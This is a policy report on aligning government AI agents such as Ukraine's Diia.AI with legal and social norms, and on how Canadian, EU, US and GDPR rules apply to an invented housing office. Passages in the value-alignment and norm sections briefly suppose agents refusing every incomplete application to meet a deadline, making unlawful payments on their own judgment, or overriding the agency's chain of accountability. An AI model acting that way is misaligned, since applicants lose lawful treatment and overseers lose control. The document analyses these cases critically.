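# Aligning AI agents in public services with society's norms, and holding government to account for them

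## AI agents in public services and what value alignment means

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions to reach a goal, such as querying a register or issuing a document, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Ukraine has offered one to citizens since September 2025, and the United Arab Emirates intends to move half of its government operations to agents within two years. Value alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human values and social norms, beyond just following literal instructions. When a government uses the system, those norms include statutes and the procedural duties of officials, and the people whose cases it handles can demand that someone answer for the outcome.

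The subject's vocabulary comes from computer science, law and the study of public administration. Writers use several of its main terms loosely, especially "agent".

### What makes a system an agent

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "agent" for systems that pursue complex, wide-ranging goals largely on their own and change something in the world around them. The definition comes from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel and has four properties. *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without a person directing each step. *Efficacy* is the power to change something outside the system, such as an entry in a register or a payment file. *Goal complexity* depends on how many smaller goals and steps are needed to carry out an instruction. *Generality* is the range of tasks and settings that a single system can handle.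 All four come in degrees, so two products sold as agents may have little in common.

A hypothetical housing-allowance office that makes one million decisions a year could use four kinds of software. A fixed-rule program, which the office's staff write line by line, would compare income and rent with the thresholds in the statute and pay or refuse. A risk-scoring model would learn from past files and give each new application a score, such as the probability of an overpayment, for an official to act on. A chatbot would answer applicants' questions about the allowance. An agent told to settle an application would look up the applicant's income, find that one employer's figures are missing, write to ask for a payslip, recalculate when it arrives, issue the decision and order the payment.

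The fixed-rule program shares two of the four properties with the agent, since it works unattended and moves money. But it has no complex goal and no range, because it performs one calculation and fails on whatever its programmers did not foresee. The risk score has hardly any efficacy. The chatbot has plenty of range but changes nothing in the office's files. Only the agent has all four properties to a considerable degree, and nobody has written down in advance the steps it will take.

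Rystrøm and colleagues cut the field more finely, into five types.

| Type | Where its decisions come from | Example | What marks the step to the next type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | Rules that people write in code | Benefit-eligibility platforms in Florida, Texas and California | The system derives its rules from data |
| Glass-box | Learned rules that experts can still read | The child-welfare screening tool of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a logistic regression that scores families from 1 to 20 | Experts can no longer read the learned logic |
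| Black-box | Learned logic that resists inspection | Amazon's abandoned model for screening job applicants | Developers train the model for general purposes and adapt it afterwards |
| General-purpose | A broadly trained model, usually from an outside supplier | New York City's MyCity chatbot | The system acts over many steps instead of answering |
| Agentic | A general-purpose model with access to tools, working in loops of reasoning and action | Estonia's Bürokratt, in its planned form | |

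The table separates AI techniques only where a technical difference affects a public value, such as a citizen's ability to contest a decision. Random forests and deep neural networks share a row because even an expert auditor cannot interpret either.

A readable rule can still be a bad one. For example, a hand-coded condition that declines benefits to anyone unemployed for more than six months without a break may shut out women on maternity leave. Fluent answers can also be wrong. New York's MyCity chatbot, launched to guide business owners through local regulation, wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. An official could have inspected the rule or read the chatbot's answer before anyone relied on it. But Rystrøm and colleagues hold that findings about the accountability of chatbots do not transfer to agents, because an agent that works across several registers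 takes many steps that no official reviews one by one.

This is a problem because research has rarely distinguished between the types. The same team examined 91 highly cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025. For 50 of them (55 per cent), they could not determine which kind of system the paper was about. In 31 per cent, the paper opened with the dangers or promises of one kind of system and then studied another, and 41 per cent drew conclusions broader than the evidence allowed. These shares are probably underestimates, because the second reader of each paper could remove a finding of imprecision but not add one. Nineteen papers examined black-box models, eleven examined general-purpose ones, and none examined an agent. The absence of agents should be interpreted more cautiously, because selection by citations works against recent papers and agents of the present kind only began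 to appear in 2023. Even so, the established literature on "AI in government" is mostly about scores and classifications, or about systems it does not clearly identify.

International bodies set different thresholds for what counts as agentic AI. In *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government adopts a definition under which agentic AI generally means several co-ordinated agents that divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods with minimal supervision. A lone assistant that issues certificates has the four properties to some degree but falls well short of that definition, and government announcements use the same word for both kinds of system.

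### What runs today and what governments have announced

Ukraine has the most fully documented service in operation. Diia is the state's web portal and phone app for official documents and services, and the digital ministry presented an assistant for it, Diia.AI, on 1 September 2025 (President of Ukraine, *The Ministry of Digital Transformation Team Presented New Digital Service Projects*, 2025). The government's own description in an OECD catalogue of AI policies, *Diia.AI* (2026), lists three functions. The assistant explains how to use the portal's services. It matches a user's situation to a service; for example, it directs a user who reports a damaged home to the reconstruction programme and guides them through the application. It also completes services inside the chat, and this third function makes it an agent. The first such service was the income certificate, which a user requests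 in a sentence and receives in their portal account. The model is Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, further trained on Ukrainian government material. Registry data stay out of the cloud, and a filter blocks suspicious queries.

The agent came to the phone app on 14 May 2026 with three more services: residency certificates for adults, residency certificates for children, and traffic fines (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, *Diia.AI on mobile*, 2026). The assistant sends notices of fines in the chat without being asked and provides a payment link, but leaves the person to make the payment. Credit reports were added by September. Roman Kyslyi, Ukraine's chief AI officer, described the steps in a 24 Канал column, *Від цифрової до агентивної держави* ("From a digital to an agentic state", 2026). The agent checks whether the user can still get a free report this year, fills in the verified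 tax number, sends the request to the credit bureau and returns the document in the chat. If the user has no free report left, it gives the date when the next one will be available.

The published counts cover different things. dev.ua's *Over 35,000 Ukrainians have already used "Diia.AI"* gives an early count of more than 1,000 certificates. By March 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026), more than 200,000 people had used the assistant and received over 6,000 certificates through it. That is about three certificates per hundred users on both dates, so most people evidently came for advice. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026) has the newest figures: more than 350,000 users and 2 million messages on the portal by June, and 3 million users of the separate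 phone app agent in its first month. This large jump is hard to interpret because the app agent also sends notices of fines by itself, and it is unclear how much a person has to do to count as a user. All these numbers come from the ministry, which still described the agent as an open beta in May, and they measure uptake rather than how often the agent made mistakes.

The programme in the United Arab Emirates is far larger and mostly still planned. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, first announced the two-year target in April 2026 (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*, 2026). In August more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop to launch the project's strategic track (Webindia123, *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government*, 2026). The Cabinet approved a strategy on 25 November. Its targets include using agentic AI across 50 per cent of government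 operations, services and procedures, training 80,000 federal employees, and cutting the time that operations take by at least half (Gulf News, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*, 2026). The Cabinet also approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will develop and run their agents, and 17 technology partners joined it two days later. Mira, an agent that will let people request government services in their own words, should open to the public in March 2027.

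How much the 50 per cent will amount to depends on what counts towards it. In August the aim, in Webindia123's wording, was to convert operations into "agentic AI-driven models", whereas the Cabinet's strategy refers to models "supported by" agentic AI. If an agent drafts a licensing office's letters but an official decides and signs, the office would fit the second phrase but arguably not the first. In the strategy, the Cabinet also promises to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent, but that figure has no clear meaning until someone sets a baseline and a way of measuring.

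The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 35 of the 36 member countries that supplied data used AI in at least one area of government. Use in public services rose from 22 of 33 countries in the 2023 edition of the survey to 27 of 36 in the 2025 edition, and use in internal processes rose from 23 of 33 to 31 of 36. Only 13 countries used AI to support policymaking. The figures cover all kinds of AI, and most of the answers describe 2023 and 2024, before any of the services above existed. Germany and the United States did not take part. The survey's examples include a Korean tool that drafts procurement documents and Iceland's chatbot Askur, neither of which appears from its description to decide cases. Only 14 of the 36 countries required a risk assessment before deployment, and 11 audited systems afterwards.

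Adoption of AI is nearly universal, but widespread adoption of agents is so far only planned. The OECD set up its working group at this stage. Its members, who come from governments in different parts of the world, wrote in September 2026 that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep such systems safe and trustworthy.

### The two halves of value alignment

Diia.AI's certificates raise few questions about values, because a certificate reproduces what a register already contains. More questions arise when an agent decides who receives something. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 publications, distinguishes alignment with instructions, intentions, preferences and values. Alignment with values, which the survey treats as the most demanding, requires a system to tell right from wrong and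 follow ethical principles.

The agent in the invented housing office would act differently depending on what it is aligned with. Suppose a manager instructs it to clear the backlog by Friday. An agent aligned only with the instruction could do so by refusing every incomplete application. An agent aligned with the manager's intention would decide the applications on their merits, and if it also followed the manager's preferences, it would send the short letters the manager likes. Suppose also that some files are incomplete because the office lost the documents. An agent aligned with values would not refuse those applicants, even if the manager would have been content with the refusals.

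Value alignment has a normative part, deciding which values or principles an agent ought to follow, and a technical part, instilling them in the agent. Developers can instil values through, for example, their choice of training data or reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour they want. Zeng and colleagues stress that the two parts depend on each other. They find no single framework of values that fits every culture and use, because the relevant norms range from universal ethics through national and industry values to the working rules of one organisation.

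Either half can fail while the other succeeds. An agent that applied the six-month unemployment condition perfectly would be a technical success, but it would still treat mothers unfairly because the norm itself is unfair, and better training would not fix that. Conversely, the invented office might adopt an excellent norm, that nobody receives a refusal before having had a chance to comment, and the agent might overlook it in one decision out of two hundred. At a million decisions a year, that would be 5,000 errors, which better rules would not prevent.

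### Discretion, public values and accountability

A public body needs value alignment as well as the law partly because rules can leave discretion, which is room for whoever applies them to choose between lawful outcomes. Say that the invented office may accept a late application if the applicant had a good reason. A caseworker can look at the hospital letter or the eviction notice and judge whether the reason is good. A fixed-rule program cannot do so, so its programmers must list in advance the reasons that count. Discretion then moves from the official at the counter into the software, a result that scholars of administration call system-level bureaucracy.

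An agent built on a language model reverses part of this movement, because it can read the hospital letter and judge the individual case again. No official makes that judgement, however, and the wording of the rule cannot settle it, since the legislature chose the phrase to leave the outcome open. The outcome will instead depend on whatever tendencies the model has acquired in training or from the office's instructions. Alignment therefore matters in these decisions, and they are also where a failure is hardest to see, because each one may look defensible on its own.

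Public values, the standards people expect of public bodies in particular, should fill that room instead. They usually include legality, impartiality, equal treatment, openness and care for people in difficulty. Rystrøm and colleagues use a list better suited to comparing systems: whether the public can inspect the logic of decisions, whether those affected receive reasons, whether the system discriminates, whether the state has the capacity to run it, and whether someone can be held responsible. Such values conflict in ordinary cases. For example, a caseworker who gives a distressed applicant an extra week shows care but strains equal treatment if the next applicant gets no extra time.

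The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, in a 2007 article, defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Courts, parliaments, auditors and ombudsmen are all forums. This definition is narrower than the common use of the word to mean responsibility or openness, and more useful here. A ministry that publishes its agent's code is being open, but it is accountable only if someone can question it and attach consequences to its answers. The actor has to be a person or an organisation, because an AI agent can produce an explanation on request but no forum can dismiss it or make it pay damages. The first candidate is the deploying agency, meaning the public body that uses the agent, as distinct from the vendor that supplies it and the developer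 that trained the model. A long chain of suppliers and co-operating agents can, however, make it hard to tell who did what.

Some of the literature treats these matters as part of social governance, a term common in Chinese policy writing. The term covers the running of public affairs by government together with other bodies, from benefits and permits to complaints and local order. It is broader than public administration in the strict sense, because a residents' committee or a contractor may do part of the work. Zeng and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese institutions, take this approach and treat alignment as a problem of institutions and co-ordination as much as of training a model.

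### Why government is a special setting

A customer who dislikes a bank's AI agent can switch banks, but a person who needs a housing allowance, a residence permit or a tax assessment has only one office to deal with. The office therefore does not lose customers when its service is bad, and it may not even notice that something is wrong. Pressure to improve has to come from complaints, appeals and elections rather than competition. Yet in the OECD survey, only 8 of 36 countries had mechanisms for citizens' feedback or complaints as part of their engagement on AI in government. Applicants can still use ordinary appeals, but they have to suspect an error first.

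The state can also collect taxes, withdraw licences and recover money it has paid out, and it can enforce each of these against a person's will. A mistaken inference that would give a shopper a poor recommendation can lead the invented office to demand repayment from a family. Scale makes this worse, because a caseworker who misunderstands what counts as income gets only their own cases wrong, while an agent that makes the same mistake applies it to everyone the rule covers.

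Finally, every decision needs a legal basis. A public authority may act only where the law gives it the power, whereas a private firm may do anything the law does not forbid. In most democracies, the authority must also give reasons for decisions that seriously affect people. An agent can therefore behave well by ordinary standards and still act unlawfully. Suppose the invented agent pays the allowance to a family in real hardship whose income is slightly above the statutory limit. The payment is unlawful unless the statute contains a hardship clause, even though many people would call it humane and a charity could make it freely. General-purpose models are trained to follow their developer's idea of helpful conduct, but an agency that adopts one must still be able to name the legal power for each thing the agent does.

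## Deciding which tasks an agent may be given

An office needs to list the tasks its agent does before it can name the legal power for each one. "Deciding housing allowances" is too broad an entry, because it covers both telling a caller which form to use and taking money back from a family.

### Seven tasks in one office

Suppose the invented housing office makes one million decisions a year, of which 800,000 grant or renew an allowance and 200,000 go against the applicant. The statute sets a formula for the amount, includes the "good reason" clause for late applications, and lets the office waive repayment of an overpayment where requiring it would be unreasonable. The table divides the work into seven tasks and rates each by how much discretion it involves, how much harm an error does, whether the office can undo that harm, and how easily someone can check the result.

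| Task | Discretion | Harm if wrong | Reversibility | Ease of checking | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Low | Moderate | Poor after a deadline | Easy for the office, hard for the applicant | Act |
| Intake | Low | Low, unless it turns someone away | Good | Easy | Act, but never turn an application away |
| Document checks | Some | Moderate | Good if caught early | Easy | Act when accepting, propose when rejecting |
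| Eligibility | Low in clear cases, otherwise high | High for refusals | Partial | Easy in clear cases, otherwise hard | Grant clear cases, propose the rest |
| Amount | None | Moderate | Good for underpayments, poor for overpayments | Very easy | Act, with a fixed-rule calculator |
| Fraud flags | High | High | Poor | Hard | Propose a check of a specific discrepancy |
| Recovery of overpayments | High | High | Poor | Moderate | Stay out |

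An agent that only gives information can still do harm, and its wrong answers leave less trace than wrong refusals. A refused applicant receives a letter and can appeal, but if the agent wrongly tells someone that they earn too much, they may never apply, and then there is no decision to appeal. The agent should therefore invite people to apply even when it expects them to be refused.

Officials should keep the power to refuse eligibility, because a mistaken refusal can lead to a family losing its home, and back pay six months later does not reverse an eviction. This is also affordable. At ten minutes a case, 200,000 refusals take about 33,000 hours, or the work of 21 people at 1,600 hours a year. At half an hour a case, they take 63 people. Mistaken grants also do harm, since the office may have to recover the overpayments. The office should therefore define in advance which cases are clear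 enough for an agent to grant, for instance those in which registers confirm every condition, rather than rely on how confident the agent appears.

Flagging suspected fraud is a poor task to give an agent because fraud is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of the million files are fraudulent, and the agent flags 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the honest ones. It would flag 8,000 fraudulent files and 49,500 honest ones, so 86 per cent of the flagged applicants would have done nothing wrong. The office would also learn little about the fraud it missed, because nobody investigates unflagged files. If the agent instead reports a specific discrepancy, such as an employer's figure that differs from the declared income, an official can at least check it and the applicant can explain it.

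Recovering an overpayment requires judging who caused it, whether the family can repay, and how hard to press them. The calculator can work out the sum, but an official should decide whether and how to collect it.

The tasks overlap. If the statute requires proof of income and the agent rejects a payslip during a document check, it has in effect decided eligibility. The office therefore has to rate each step by its effect on the applicant rather than by the name of the task.

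### How automation moves discretion

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that the routines and shortcuts of teachers, police officers and welfare workers become, in effect, the policy that citizens experience. These officials have more cases than they have time for, so they ration their attention and sort people into types. Officials at two counters in the same building can apply the same statute quite differently.

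In 2002, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers had changed decision-making in large Dutch agencies, such as the one that paid student grants. They distinguished three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials decide cases from paper files. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they still decide, but an electronic form and its decision tree narrow their choices. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles ordinary cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff mostly build the system, manage it or answer questions about it.

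Some discretion remains in the third stage, but the designers now exercise it. They have to decide, for example, whether an empty income field means zero or unknown, and that choice applies to every file. Bovens and Zouridis thought that such agencies carried out the law almost perfectly, but worried about who would check the designers' power and how difficult cases would get a fair hearing. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that thousands of intersecting rules can be more than a person can follow, so the designers may not know everything they have decided.

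A language-model agent weighs clauses such as "good reason", and it also makes many small choices that hardly look like decisions. When a payslip is missing, the agent in the invented office might send one reminder or two, wait ten days or thirty, contact the employer, or close the file. Two applicants with the same income could get different results because only one got a second reminder. This is the rationing that Lipsky described, except that no official does it and no designer wrote it down. The tone of the applicant's letter might affect the choice, and a new version of the model could change the practice in every file overnight without any change in the rules.

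The office can take back much of this discretion by setting a written procedure that requires two reminders, a 21-day period, and an official's approval to close a file. Intake's low rating for discretion is justified only once the office has done this.

### Arguments for and against delegating judgement

The case for delegation rests on speed, consistency and access. A family that gets its allowance in a day instead of six weeks may keep its tenancy. An agent can take an application at midnight in a language that no caseworker speaks. It can also treat like cases alike where caseworkers differ. As Lipsky's work shows, the fair comparison is with real, overloaded officials. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* groups the possible benefits under productivity, responsiveness and accountability, and lists inaction as a risk for governments.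 But it finds only weak evidence that gains for individual workers become gains for whole organisations. It also says that governments owe people a higher duty of care than companies do, especially in fields such as welfare benefits.

Most of these advantages do not require the agent to exercise discretion. In the invented office, most of the time saved would come from clear cases, and neither translation nor accepting an application at midnight requires a judgement about entitlement.

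Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson argue for keeping responsibility with people in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025). They warn of "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility is lost because people treat a machine as the one that decided. They attribute these sinks to the design of systems and institutions rather than to AI itself. They do not oppose AI in government, but they set three conditions for its use: there must be clear lines of accountability to humans, the people who work with the system must be able to verify that it functions correctly, and its use must not damage the bureaucracy's legitimacy or its stewardship of public affairs.

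One reply is that the head of an agency already answers for a million decisions without having made any of them, and could answer for an agent's decisions in the same way. This is convincing for clear cases, because staff can check the result by recomputing it, as the second condition requires. It is much weaker for the "good reason" clause. Staff could compare the agent's judgement only with another person's judgement, not with a correct answer, so the agency head would be vouching for something that nobody had checked.

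Defenders of delegation can rightly point out that a caseworker's judgement is also opaque, and that an office can test an agent on a thousand letters, which it could not do with an official. This is a good argument for letting the agent propose decisions and recording where officials disagree. If officials accept nearly every hospital stay of more than three days as a reason, the office can adopt that as a published rule and let the agent apply it. A person who can answer for the rule will then have chosen it. Applicants with other reasons would still go to an official.

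German law sets a similar limit. Since 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a fully automated administrative act only where a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

### Canada's impact levels

The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* bases the human involvement a system requires on its impact level. The four levels range from Level I, where effects are often brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are often irreversible and perpetual. In the 2023 text, a system at Level I or II may decide without direct human involvement, but at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its summary of the changes, in *Progress on AI in government*, mentions transparency, senior-level accountability, and testing and monitoring,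 but no change to this rule.

The directive covers any system that replaces or assists judgement, even if an official makes the final decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes estimating the probability of fraud, recommending approval or denial of a benefit, and summarising a client's information for an officer who determines eligibility. The directive does not cover checking that an applicant has filled in the mandatory fields, or calculations from published formulas and clear statutory criteria such as a minimum age.

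The level comes from a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 risk questions give a raw score of up to 169 points, and its 41 mitigation questions give a mitigation score of up to 77. The final score is the raw score, reduced by 15 per cent if the mitigation score is at least 80 per cent of its maximum. A final score of up to 25 per cent of the maximum raw score means Level I, up to 50 per cent Level II, up to 75 per cent Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

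Suppose the invented office's agent scores 90 raw points, or 53 per cent. That puts it at Level III, where an official must make each final decision. If the office can claim 62 mitigation points for steps such as consultations, audit trails and privacy measures, the score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent. The agent is then at Level II and may decide alone, although a wrong refusal harms a family as much as before.

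Another difficulty is that the weighting limits how much the severity of a decision can count. The questions about the decision and its impact, including duration and reversibility, are worth at most 60 points together, while those about data are worth 55. A system with the worst possible answers on decision and impact would reach only 36 per cent, which is Level II, if it scored zero on everything else, though no real system would. Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so ignorance lowers the score. The level is useful as a minimum standard, but is a poor reason to override the ratings in the table above.

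### The EU's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose. Point 5(a) of Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Recital 58 names housing assistance and states that applicants typically depend on such benefits and are vulnerable in relation to the authority.

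The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it put out for consultation, explain how to apply the list. In the Commission's page of worked examples, *Essential Services*, a system that only recommends a decision to a case handler would be high-risk. So would one that flags applications for possible fraud, even though a human investigates, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises the draft guidelines as saying that human involvement does not affect the classification.

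Translating an application is exempt as a narrow procedural task, and so is summarising medical reports for a case handler who must review the relevant information before deciding. A provider that relies on this exemption must still document its assessment and register the system. Routing an application to the competent office is not covered by point 5(a).

In one pair of examples, a chatbot that answers a case handler's factual questions, such as the applicant's age, is exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's case is high-risk. This distinction is awkward to apply to a language-model agent, which can do both in one conversation. An agent that took a housing file from intake to payment would probably be high-risk as a whole, because evaluating eligibility is one of its purposes. The invented office therefore has a reason to buy separate, limited tools for providing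 information and for translation.

High-risk status brings duties such as risk management and human oversight, but it does not prohibit automated decisions. The duties for systems on the Annex III list were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

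This transition is generous, because one unit lawfully in service before the date qualifies later units of the same type and model. If a supplier installed its agent in one town in November 2027, the invented office could buy the same agent in 2029 and have until August 2030 to comply. But suppliers often replace the language models inside their agents, and a replacement might count as a significant change, which would end the grace period early.

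### The US "high-impact" category

The US federal government uses a single category, high-impact AI, which the Office of Management and Budget set out in Memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including deciding requests for critical federal benefits, such as access to public housing, and detecting fraud in those benefits. As in the EU, a system can be in the category even if humans oversee it.

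Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place for high-impact systems, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, human oversight and a route of appeal. They must stop using systems that do not comply, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it would not cover a city housing office that used its own software. Whether a system counts as high-impact also depends on how "principal basis" is read. A document check that only informs an official might fall outside the category, but one whose result normally settles the application should fall within it.

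### When a score counts as a decision

The three schemes above regulate systems, whereas Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, protects the person affected by a decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. A benefits office would normally need such a law.

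The word "solely" seemed to leave a wide gap. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) used evidence on migration and asylum to argue that the legal definitions fit public administration badly, because the systems used there often assist officials without replacing them. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that its customers made the decisions.

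The court disagreed. It read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's final step counted as the decision, the applicant would lose protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

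The ruling concerned two companies and a contract, so applying it to the internal steps of a public office is an inference, though the reasoning carries over well. If officials in the invented office only glanced at the file before approving nearly every refusal the agent proposed, a court could treat the agent's proposal as the decision. A high approval rate alone would not prove that the agent was in effect deciding, because its proposals might be right. The office would have to show that officials examined the evidence and had the time and authority to decide differently, which is a reason to allow half an hour per case rather than ten minutes.

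Article 22 has a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as the health data in a hospital letter that excuses a late application. An automated decision may rest on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both again require safeguards. The "good reason" cases are therefore legally harder to automate, as well as harder to check.

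The Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, keeping the exception for decisions authorised by law. This proposal is separate from the omnibus on AI. In April 2026, member states were still negotiating over the Council of the European Union's *Presidency revised compromise text of the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

### The housing office under each rule

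The next table applies all four rules to the invented office, as if each one governed it. The entries for recovery show what would follow if the office used the agent for recovery despite the advice not to.

| Task | Canada's directive | EU AI Act | US memorandum | GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Outside if the agent only directs people to websites | Outside if it does not evaluate eligibility | Probably not high-impact | No decision |
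| Intake | Outside for checks of mandatory fields | Outside for routing, exempt for translation | Probably not high-impact | No decision unless it turns someone away |
| Document checks | Covered if they assist an official's judgement | Exempt for summaries that an official reviews, high-risk for flagging irregularities | Depends on the weight of the result | Applies if a rejection settles the case |
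| Eligibility | Covered | High-risk | Presumed high-impact | Applies to automatic grants, and probably to proposals that officials merely approve |
| Amount, by fixed formula | Outside | Outside, since the Act excludes purely hand-written rules | Outside, for the same reason | Applies if no official decides |
| Fraud flags | Covered | High-risk | Presumed high-impact | Probably applies if a flag in practice stops payment |
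| Recovery | Covered | High-risk | Probably high-impact | Applies if no official decides |

The rules are consistent on eligibility and fraud flags but differ on calculating the payment. Only Article 22 covers the calculator, because it applies to automated decisions of any kind, yet a programmer's error in the formula could underpay every family in the country. An office that tested only what AI rules require would miss such an error.

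The rules also differ on the effect of an official's signature. A system stays within the Canadian, European or American scheme even if an official signs its decisions, though Canada requires a human to decide at the upper two levels. A signature can take a decision outside Article 22, but only if the official really decides. The plan in the first table would therefore need a statute that authorises automatic grants and calculations and provides safeguards. The 200,000 adverse decisions could go ahead without such a statute only if officials really considered each one.

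## Settling which norms the agent must follow

Even within the tasks it is allowed to perform, the agent in the invented housing office will face conflicting demands. The statute sets an income limit, the ministry wants the backlog cleared, the office's manual allows 21 days for missing documents, and an applicant writes that the landlord will not wait that long. The office has to decide in advance which of these takes priority. Otherwise, the agent will resolve the conflict in a way that nobody chose.

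### The legal order of authority

A public body's norms come from five main sources, which the table lists from the highest authority to the lowest.

| Source | Example in the invented office | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution and rights | Religion must not affect a decision | Usually a special majority, with courts interpreting the text |
| Statute | The income limit and the formula for the allowance | The legislature |
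| Principles of administrative law | Applicants can comment before a refusal | Courts, or the legislature where it has codified them |
| Agency policy | Two reminders and 21 days for a missing payslip | The head of the office |
| The citizen's own request | Letters in another language, or a phone call instead | The applicant |

A lower source may settle what a higher one leaves open, but may not contradict it. The office can set a 21-day period if the statute sets none, but not if the statute gives applicants 30 days. An applicant can choose the language of the letters but not the income limit. If an applicant's letter tells the agent to approve the claim, the agent should treat this as information about what the applicant wants, not as an instruction.

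The principles of administrative law do not always rank third. Germany has put many of them into a statute, while courts elsewhere derive some from the constitution and use them to interpret statutes. These principles also limit how strictly an office can apply its own policy. English courts, for example, expect an authority with discretion to stay open to exceptional cases, so an agent that applied the 21-day rule without exception could break a higher norm.

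### Macro, meso and micro values

Zeng and colleagues instead rank values on three levels. The macro level consists of universal ethics, which they draw from psychological theories of morality and from published lists of principles for AI. One of those lists condenses 84 sets of guidelines into eleven principles, including transparency, privacy and dignity. The meso level covers the values of a country, a culture or an industry, along with its policies and standards. The micro level covers what a single organisation wants from a particular task. Higher levels constrain lower ones. The survey leaves out the values of individuals, so its scheme doesn't cover the applicant's own request.

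The levels help an office buying software. Zeng and colleagues argue that a system suited to many settings need only respect universal values, but one made for a particular organisation must also meet national, industry and in-house norms. A housing office that buys a general-purpose agent should therefore expect to add the lower two levels itself.

The levels are less helpful when norms conflict. If a manager wants to refuse incomplete applications before the statutory period ends, the national norm outranks the organisation's, so the agent should wait, which is the right answer. But ranking norms by level gives the wrong answer for the family in hardship whose income is slightly above the limit. Care for people in need is a macro value and the income limit is a meso norm, so the ranking seems to require the unlawful payment. The ranking also gives no answer when a distressed applicant asks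 for an extra week, because care and fairness are both macro values.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that values can conflict within a level and between levels, as when a national requirement of transparency clashes with an organisation's interest in privacy. The closest they come to a solution is in recruitment, where they want systems to satisfy the law, equality and privacy before optimising anything else. However, they offer no general procedure for resolving conflicts, and they also describe value systems as elastic and dependent on context, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed ranking.

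The scheme also names no one to settle conflicts between norms. Governments set benchmarks for public safety, social equity and privacy, industry bodies write standards for their sectors, and developers define the goals of particular applications. In public services, the government that sets the benchmarks also runs the agent, so a ministry could relax a benchmark that its own agent had failed to meet. The office can best use the three levels as a checklist of places to look for norms. To decide which norm prevails, it needs the legal order and, where the law leaves a choice open, someone with the authority to choose.

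### Aligned with the agency or with society

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. Social alignment therefore accounts for externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated.

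In one of their examples, a developer called Mark has a recommendation system that maximises the time people spend on a social network and also makes them more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on regardless, social alignment has failed, even though the software and its effects are the same.

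There is a strong democratic case for aligning a government's agent directly with the agency that instructs it. Voters elect a parliament, ministers answer to that parliament, and officials carry out the ministers' policies. An agent that acted on its own idea of the public good would break this chain of accountability, and nobody elected the company that trained it. But an agent that always obeys will also carry out mistaken and illegal instructions, and it will obey anyone who gains control of it.

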